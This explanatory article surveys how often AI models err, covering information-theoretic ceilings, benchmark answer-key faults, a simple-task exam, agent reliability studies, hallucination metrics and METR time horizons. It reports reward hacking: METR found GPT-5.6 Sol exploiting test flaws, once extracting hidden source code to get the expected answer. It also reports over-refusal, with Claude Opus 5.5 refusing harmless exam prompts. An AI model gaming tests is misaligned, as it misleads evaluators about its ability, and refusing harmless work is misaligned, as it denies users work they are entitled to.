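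R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If the prompt resolves 1.5 of the 2 bits on average, R* is 0.75.

A larger or better-designed model cannot supply the missing half bit. Any model computes its output from the prompt, perhaps with some random sampling, but the random draws are unrelated to the right dose. The output therefore cannot carry more information about the dose than the prompt does, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

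The missing half bit may have more than one source. Suppose 0.4 bits are missing because the prompt leaves out the child's weight, and 0.1 because doctors reasonably disagree about how cautious to be. Dividing by the original 2 bits gives a resolvable gap of 0.20 and a subjective gap of 0.05. Stating the weight would raise the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.95, and on Majumdar's account no further information could raise it beyond that. He sorts tasks into three classes according to which gaps they have:

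| Class | What settles the right output | Examples | R* now | R* with all relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | The prompt alone | Formal proofs, arithmetic, completely specified code | 1 | 1 |
| Ideally verifiable | The prompt and information that exists elsewhere | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis | Below 1 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | Partly a judgement with no fixed answer | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Below 1 | Below 1 |

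Similar-looking requests can belong to different classes. Majumdar contrasts drafting a legal contract with writing a persuasive legal argument, whose success depends partly on who reads it.

Factual questions do not fit this scheme well. The question "When was Albert Einstein born?" does not contain the date, yet models answer it correctly because they learned the date in training. This violates the assumption in Majumdar's proof that a model has no access to the missing context. If we instead treat the date as a fixed feature of the world, the question alone determines the answer, so R* is 1 for a stranger's birthday as well as for Einstein's. The ceiling works best for things that vary from one request to the next, such as a patient's weight. The single-occurrence bound is better suited to gaps in what a model learned.

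### From missing information to an error rate

R* is not an accuracy, but Fano's inequality, a standard result from the 1950s, converts the missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose a model picks one of the four doses and is wrong with probability e. Someone who sees its choice needs at most h(e) bits, on average, to find out whether it is right, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If it is wrong, they need at most log₂ 3 bits more to identify the right dose among the other three. Together these must cover the missing half bit:

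h(e) + e × log₂ 3 ≥ 0.5

The smallest e that satisfies this is about 0.074, so even the best possible model gets at least 7.4% of the doses wrong.

The true minimum can be higher, depending on where the uncertainty lies. Here are two hospitals whose prompts both leave half a bit unresolved on average:

- At hospital A, every prompt makes one dose 92.6% likely and each of the others about 2.5% likely. The best model always picks the likeliest dose and is wrong 7.4% of the time.
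- At hospital B, three-quarters of the prompts settle the dose completely, and the rest give no clue at all. The best model is always right on the clear prompts and wrong on three-quarters of the others, which makes 18.75% overall.

Hospital B has the higher error rate, but its problem is easier because a model there can decline every prompt that gives no clue and make no errors on the rest. At hospital A every prompt looks alike, so abstaining on some of them would leave the error rate on the others at 7.4%. R* is the same for both hospitals, so it does not reflect this difference.

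Majumdar's inequality for the failure rate is more general than this calculation but much looser. In the four-dose example it gives no minimum above zero. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry at most about 1,660 bits. With R* at 0.75, the inequality gives a minimum above zero for such an answer only if the uncertainty about the right answer, after allowing for acceptable variations, exceeds about 1,250 bits, which is three-quarters of the uncertainty in a random string of tokens. Majumdar acknowledges that the bound is trivial for tasks whose outputs are nearly determined.

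### Where the ceiling can mislead

Uncertainty about the exact output need not cause errors. Suppose a programming task has eight correct solutions that differ only in their variable names, and the answer key contains one of them, chosen at random. The task description leaves 3 bits unresolved, so R* is below 1, but a model that writes any of the eight is right every time. Majumdar avoids this problem for code by counting programs with the same behavior as one output.

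The same correction applies to writing. A thousand different thank-you letters might all please their recipients, in which case their variety imposes no minimum error rate. A minimum arises only when the prompt does not settle which outputs are acceptable. If half of readers want a poem to rhyme and the other half hate rhymes, any single poem will disappoint half of them. Even then, some users can say what they want, and Majumdar counts stated style preferences as resolvable. The subjective gap is what remains when nobody could have specified the preference in advance, and it is hard to say how large that gap is for any real task.

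Majumdar looks for ceilings in published test results by checking whether the five best models on each test have similar scores. On most of the writing tests, their scores were similar and well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where their scores were similar, they were nearly perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the theory. Leading models could also stall together because they share training data and methods, or because a test's answer key contains mistakes.

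Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data, cause a similar confusion. They contain a constant that researchers often call irreducible error, which Majumdar identifies with the uncertainty left after reading the input. This constant measures how unpredictable text is, so it does not show that a certain share of answers must be wrong. For example, nobody can reliably predict the next word after "My favourite colour is", but a model that continues with "blue" has not made a mistake.

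A task can have a ceiling of 1 even if no model can reach it in practice. An encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it together determine the original text, so R* for decrypting it is 1. But if the encryption scheme is sound, nobody without the private key has a practical way to decrypt the message. A model may also fall short of the ceiling on easier tasks because it misreads the prompt or makes a calculation error.

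### Changing what the model is told

Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, can remove some of these limits because it changes the input, as can search, software tools and questions to the user. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the ceiling and raises it by at most the resolvable gap, but this result is for the best possible model. A real model may rely on an outdated web page or miss the relevant line in a long document. Kalai and colleagues point out that search may also find nothing, leaving the model to guess or abstain, and that it may not help with errors such as miscounting letters.

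Most of the errors these arguments describe are therefore irreducible only when the training data and prompt lack the information needed to answer. A model that must guess a stranger's birthday will be wrong 99.7% of the time, but one with access to the register of births can look it up. A few questions, such as what tomorrow's lottery numbers will be, have answers that nobody can know in advance, and a model can decline to answer them.

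A hospital can act on this by making the child's weight a required field and letting the model refer unclear cases to a pharmacist. Majumdar also advises firms that they can automate fully verifiable tasks directly. That does not follow from his theorem, because a ceiling of 1 does not show how often the hospital's own model gets the dose right.

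## Error rates measured in current models

The error rate of a model that is usually right is hard to estimate well. Faulty test questions can outnumber the model's mistakes, and those mistakes may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

### Faulty questions and real mistakes

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key. Once the leading models score 90 or 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on the key and move on to harder tasks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by giving several models the same questions from 15 older benchmarks, mostly of school mathematics, logic and reading. Whenever a model's answer differed from the key, the researchers read the question themselves and, if they found a fault, corrected the key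 or removed the question.

Faulty questions caused 48% of the apparent model errors on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 77% of those on SVAMP, a similar set. Of the 300 questions taken from GSM8K, 26 were discarded, including one that gives the number of cattle stalls first as ten and later as twenty.

The other errors were the models' own mistakes. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, got 0.75% of the cleaned questions wrong on average, and the weakest got 11% wrong. One question asked what got full of ink when somebody stirred coffee with a pen, and most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Some mistakes followed a pattern. In a problem about how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 pupils, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737 but then rounded it up to 738, although 737 was already a whole number. It made this mistake more often when the right answer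 had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number.

Much better models have since replaced these, but the statistical problem remains. OpenAI's o1 answered all 694 questions correctly in the four simplest sets of arithmetic problems. A model with a true error rate of 0.43% would do the same one time in twenty, so the perfect score doesn't show that o1 never errs. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 questions answered without a mistake.

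### Sixteen answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, built by Kelly and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent measurement of error rates on simple tasks. They began with social-media posts that showed models failing at very easy tasks, sorted the failures by the skill involved, and wrote new tasks of the same kinds. Each task had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

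They then wrote variants of each task, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but keeping the logic. After they removed ambiguous and faulty items, 544 prompts remained, in 136 families of four. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without search or software tools.

The strictest score is for whole families. Pick four of the six answers to each prompt in a family at random, and work out the probability that all 16 are right. A single wrong answer among the family's 24 cuts this probability from 1 to 1/3. Here are the scores for eight of the models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning:

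| Model | Right on a single try | All 4 answers to a prompt right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
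| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The models rarely fail for lack of capability, since even the weakest got at least one of the 16 answers right in more than 98% of families. Small differences between models on a single try (first column) become large when every answer has to be right (last column). Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and by 29.4 on the second.

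### How the failures cluster

Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, that figure would be only about 70% (0.978^16). The number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in fewer families.

Astra's errors are concentrated because it fails the same prompts repeatedly. It got at least one of four answers right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%, so its four answers were a mix of right and wrong only 0.4% of the time. These figures imply that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts on all six runs and almost never failed the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is far less consistent, with mixed answers 31% of the time.

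Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on every run, and the rest from prompts that it failed on only some runs. An operator can remove many of the occasional failures by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but this does not correct the failures that occur on every run.

Even when a model fails consistently on a prompt, that failure is a poor predictor of failure on closely related prompts, which makes it hard for an operator to tell which jobs to keep away from the model. If Astra's failures on the four prompts in a family were independent, its 97.5% success rate on individual prompts would give a family score of 0.975^4, or 90.4%, only two points below its actual score. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of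 the four prompts. Failures therefore cluster mostly on individual prompts and much less on types of task.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. Using a second model to check the first therefore catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

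### Pictures and extra reasoning

Misread pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes, then repeated the labeling with Gemini 4 Carbon, and the labels matched 84% of the time. The 73% figure is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts contain an image, but the models also do worse on those prompts. The nine best models get all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families and in 64% to 89% of the families with images.

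When a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element in 40% of cases. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the detail that the examiners had changed. The smallest models failed to carry out simple text procedures 132 times, and in 42 of those failures they worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

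More reasoning before the answer helps much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, the extra effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects. This fits the explanation that a model that misperceives a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

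The benefit of reasoning also varies between models. Astra's overall family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4% when its average reasoning length increased from 14 to 204 tokens, whereas Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from using twelve times as many tokens. Reducing reasoning can therefore make one model much less reliable and leave another unaffected, so a buyer has to test the effect on each model.

### What the exam's error rates leave out

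These percentages don't estimate how often models err in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original task only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar test to the variants. Because this excluded tasks that all the models consistently got right, Astra's everyday error rate on elementary tasks is presumably much lower than 2.2%, though the exam doesn't measure how much lower.

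The answer key raises a smaller doubt. Another model graded the answers, and an audit flagged 3% of those marked wrong as possibly correct or at least defensible. That figure is an average over 18 models. It could be higher for Astra, because a faulty key adds about the same number of apparent errors to every model's total, and Astra makes very few real ones. Some of its consistent failures, which occur on about 11 prompts, may be the examiners' mistakes.

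Refusals also count as failures, as they would in an unattended system. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, although nothing in the exam is dangerous. These refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

### Whether the rate is falling

The error rate on this fixed set of tasks has dropped quickly. GPT-5.5 helped to select the prompts, which puts it at a disadvantage, so its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not, is a fairer starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on 12.8% of single tries, GPT-6 Astra on 3.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra on 2.2%. Anthropic's models improved later, from 18.7% wrong for Claude Opus 5 to 14.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 6.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures do not show the minimum error rate on elementary tasks, if there is one.

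Measurements on agents look less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One consists of the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that are sound. The other, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps.

Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats. After each task, the agent stated how confident it was. The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and the researchers reported the severity of failures separately.

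Over the 24 months, the overall reliability score lagged behind accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The components of reliability also improved unevenly:

- Agents still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed it on another, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet many remained sensitive to a mere rewording of the instructions.
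- Calibration improved. Discrimination (lower confidence on the tasks that fail) improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
- The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the commonest violation.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that agents fail as often as ever, and that would be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

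(2p − 1)²

An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A better model that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04, even though it fails less often. The overall score can therefore stay flat while the error rate falls. The finding does show that users have gained little ability to predict the outcome of a particular run, which matters when nobody checks the result.

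McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reach the more favourable conclusion that newer models are generally more consistent at solving tasks within their ability. Working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they compared six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and ten models on a sixth benchmark of hacking challenges. For tasks that a model had solved in at least two separate runs, they measured the share of runs in which it found a solution. After adjusting for task difficulty, this share was higher for newer models on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations.

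This measure leaves out the tasks that a model never solves, so an agent can't score well by failing consistently. But it is generous about repeated attempts, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, and in all of the hacking runs, the software also reported whether the model had succeeded. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Like pass@k, the results are a better guide to work with an automatic check than to a conversation with a customer.

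Both studies stop before the GPT-6 generation, so neither can show whether the recent drop on elementary tasks extends to agents. An essay from the middle of 2026, arachnemag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, collects ten further benchmarks and concludes that models cannot yet take over even moderately complex office work without costly oversight. Its figures for two of them illustrate how differently failures can be distributed:

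| Benchmark | Model | Success on a single try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Banking (customer support) | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (four tries) |
| TaxBench (tax work) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (five tries) |

If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, the banking agent would succeed four times in a row on only 0.37^4, or 1.9%, of tasks. It did so on 21%, so it can do some tasks dependably even though its average is poor. For the tax model, the same calculation gives 0.78^5, or 28.9%, almost exactly the reported figure. Any variation in difficulty between tasks would have raised that figure, so either every tax task carried nearly the same risk, which is hard to believe, or somebody calculated the 29% from the average instead of measuring it. If the risk was nearly the same for every task, a tax firm would have no safe subset of tasks to hand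 over.

### Errors of fact

Factual recall needs a separate measure because a model that lacks a fact can abstain. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions carry no penalty, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

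The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not give the right one. It is not the share of the model's answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 5 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 72 has a rate of 10%, although it made more false statements.

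Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were partial or missing. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much.

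Recall has also improved fast. On the original questions, the best net score was 4.8 at launch in November 2025, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in the last results before the revision, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Over a shorter period, the best accuracy on those questions rose from the 57% Artificial Analysis recorded for GPT-5.5 to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's 79% understates the progress since then.

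The 12% error rate on these questions, like the figures from Humanity's First Exam, does not represent everyday use, because the test is meant to reach the limits of what models know. The results do show that a developer can choose between more correct answers and fewer false ones. A firm that wants a research assistant might prefer Fable 5.2, while one that gives customers unchecked answers might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

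### Whether difficulty predicts failure

Language models can fail at easy jobs even when they can do harder ones, so an operator can't rely on them simply by giving them easy jobs. People usually decide how far to trust a human colleague by how hard the job is, since an accountant who can handle a merger, for example, can presumably add up a column of figures.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested this assumption on three families of models of the time. People rated the difficulty of questions in areas such as addition, anagrams and science, and the study compared their ratings with the models' performance. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. The larger, more heavily trained models abstained less and gave more wrong answers to questions that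 earlier models had avoided. The finding about abstention no longer holds for every leading model, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results show.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human errors come at the edge of a person's knowledge, occur in clusters, and are often accompanied by an admission of ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say that they don't know calculus well. They argued that a language model's errors come at seemingly random times, are spread evenly over topics, and are stated as confidently as its correct answers.

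The newer data support only part of this description. Model errors concentrate heavily on pictures and, in the best models, on the same few prompts every time, so they are not evenly spread. The rounding error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet also followed a rule, though not one a teacher would have guessed. But Schneier and Sanders were right that model errors do not cluster as human errors do. A person who can read the colours of the letters on one sign can generally read them on the next, but an operator can infer little from a model's failure on one prompt about how it will handle near-identical ones.

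In Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do better on the kinds of task that people found harder. People did worst on the mathematical and rule-following tasks, with 76% correct, and best on the vision tasks, with 84%. Models did best on the mathematical tasks, with 98%, and worst on the vision tasks, with 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. On the original tasks in the final exam, models scored 89% on those that all four human testers had solved and 93% on those that one tester had missed.

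How Kelly and colleagues selected tasks may explain some of this reversal. Current models are so good at arithmetic and text editing that only long or fiddly tasks trip them up, and people make mistakes on those too. With images, a model may fail on a simple picture of overlapping keys that people find easy. The exam covers only elementary tasks, so it does not contradict the finding of Zhou and colleagues that difficulty matters over a wider range. But it does undermine the inference that a task is safe to give a model because a child could do it.

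A model's confidence could in principle replace human intuition as a warning sign, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the exam prompts they failed, against 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not indicate failure. For agents, the mixed results of Rabanser and colleagues mean that a confidence threshold that works for airline bookings may fail for web research. An operator therefore has to measure failures on the actual job. Counting objects, for example, is among the weakest skills of current models, even though counting surgical instruments in a photograph looks like an ideal task to delegate.

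## How errors add up over long tasks

A job with many steps can fail at any of them. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and a single mistake spoils the job, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − e)^n

If a model has the same probability e of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, its probability of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that probability is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. With e at 0.1%, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

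Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this formula in 2023 to argue that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". He treated each token as a step and assumed that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. If all three assumptions held, a model with any error rate above zero would almost certainly fail at a long enough task.

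The formula also has a more hopeful side, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Solving it for the number of steps that a model completes with probability s gives

n = ln s / ln(1 − e)

Raising a model's accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, increases the length of task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. For a 99% chance of success, the better model is still limited to tasks of about 10 steps.

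### Errors in a few decisions

Most tokens are easy to predict from the words around them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5 to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context or wider knowledge. They call these key tokens, and give k of them a higher error rate than the other n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If 50 key tokens in a 1,000-token text each have an error rate of 1% and the rest each have an error rate of 0.001%, the formula gives a 60% chance that the whole text is correct. That chance would be 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%.

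That comparison overstates the effect of concentrating errors in a few tokens, because the average error rate also drops, from 1% to about 0.05%. A model with a uniform error rate of 0.05% would also get all 1,000 tokens right about 60% of the time, so concentrating the errors makes almost no difference by itself.

Distinguishing key tokens from other tokens matters only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. If k grows with the square root of n, a text 100 times as long has only 10 times as many key tokens. If k stops growing altogether and the other tokens become practically error-free, extra length adds practically no risk of error. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the error rates for both kinds of token together on one benchmark. Their most direct evidence is that about 9%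 of tokens in natural text are key tokens, but if that share stayed constant as texts got longer, the chance of an error-free text would still fall exponentially with length.

Their follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), is mainly about kinds of failure that recur in restricted domains, but it also re-examines several studies that found steep declines on long tasks. In those studies, success depended more on features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, than on the number of tokens. The follow-up concedes that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. An essay defending one thesis may contain only a few such decisions even if it is long, but an agent booking 200 hotel rooms has to choose the right dates 200 times.

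### Errors that depend on one another

Dependence between errors can make a long task more or less likely to succeed. Suppose a model misreads an instruction at the start of one run in ten and then makes mistakes on 10% of the steps in that run, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of runs complete 100 steps correctly, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Dependence hurts when an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

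Majumdar argues that this harm depends on the type of output. He measures the link between two tokens by how much knowing one helps to predict the other when the prompt and all the other tokens are already known. In code, the strong links are mostly between nearby tokens, such as matching brackets, though a few, such as those between uses of a variable name, span longer distances. In a poem, rhyme and tone link distant lines. He concludes that mistakes in code tend to stay local, while one early mistake can spoil a whole poem.

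His mathematics supports only half of this contrast. It uses a factor γ(L), which represents the extra loss of reliability that earlier errors cause in an output of L tokens. For constants c₁ and c₂ above zero:

- With short-range links, γ(L) ≥ e^(−c₁L).
- With long-range links, γ(L) ≤ 2e^(−c₂L).

The second line means that long-range links make the loss exponential. The first line means only that the loss with short-range links is no worse than exponential, which Majumdar's definitions already guarantee for every kind of output. He has therefore not proved that code avoids exponential loss. His proofs also assume that later tokens never correct an earlier error.

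He does allow for an outside checker that inspects the output so far and replaces anything wrong before the model continues. Such a checker can help a lot with code, where a missing bracket or a wrong data type shows up at once, but not much with a poem, because whether a line works may depend on lines the model has not yet written.

### Repairing errors and repeating them

To test whether a model's error rate stays constant during a task, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn, they gave the model one of the words, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through 15 turns.

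The error rate on individual turns also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share increased. Very large models performed well with a long history if it was correct, but they too made more mistakes when it contained wrong answers that appeared to be their own. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because training teaches models to continue a text the way it began.

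Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 were equally likely to make a mistake on each addition, and its mistakes were independent, its result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These are models from 2025, and the task is artificial. A model that stays accurate on later steps has not necessarily corrected its earlier mistakes, since a running total that is wrong at turn 10 stays wrong unless someone recalculates it.

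Reasoning does not make the error rate constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, a chain of sums in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The second half went far worse, so the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was 49.5 percentage points lower than if the second half had gone as well as the first.

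A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of Qwen3-8B's loss and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. An operator may therefore be able to lower the error rate per step by splitting a long job into pieces with short prompts, before adding any checks.

Zhao took the task from *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026), which proposes a mechanism for mistakes in long, repetitive calculations. Transformers use a process called attention to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate, and that the model outputs a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, roughly a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely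 matched the accuracy of three 2025 models on a variety of tasks, though not all. If they are right, a model can fail at a long calculation even when it has learned the procedure correctly.

### How long a task current agents can complete

Running totals are easy to study, but few people need an agent for them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A 12-hour horizon therefore measures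 task difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, and agents usually finish much faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
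| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its test contains so few tasks that long. The file has no figures for later models.

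Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

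### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why agents fail more on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is (1 − e)^n with minutes as the steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 50% horizon, T, acts as a half-life, since each further T of work cuts the chance of success in half:

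P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here is what this implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of T | Longest task if T is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 0.015 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 minute |

The half-life model fitted METR's first results, from March 2025, about as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data. The half-life model fits newer language models less well. All six ratios in METR's newer data are below 0.32, so requiring 80% success shortens the feasible task by more than the half-life model predicts.

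A ratio below 0.32 would make sense if agents faced most of their risk of failure early in a task. Ord has come to think that they do. Zhao quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", where the hazard rate is the risk of failure per minute.

But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It fails 27% of one-hour tasks. Lengthening the tasks from eight hours to nine reduces its successes by only about 4.5%, because it already fails nearly all the harder tasks at eight hours. The risk per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

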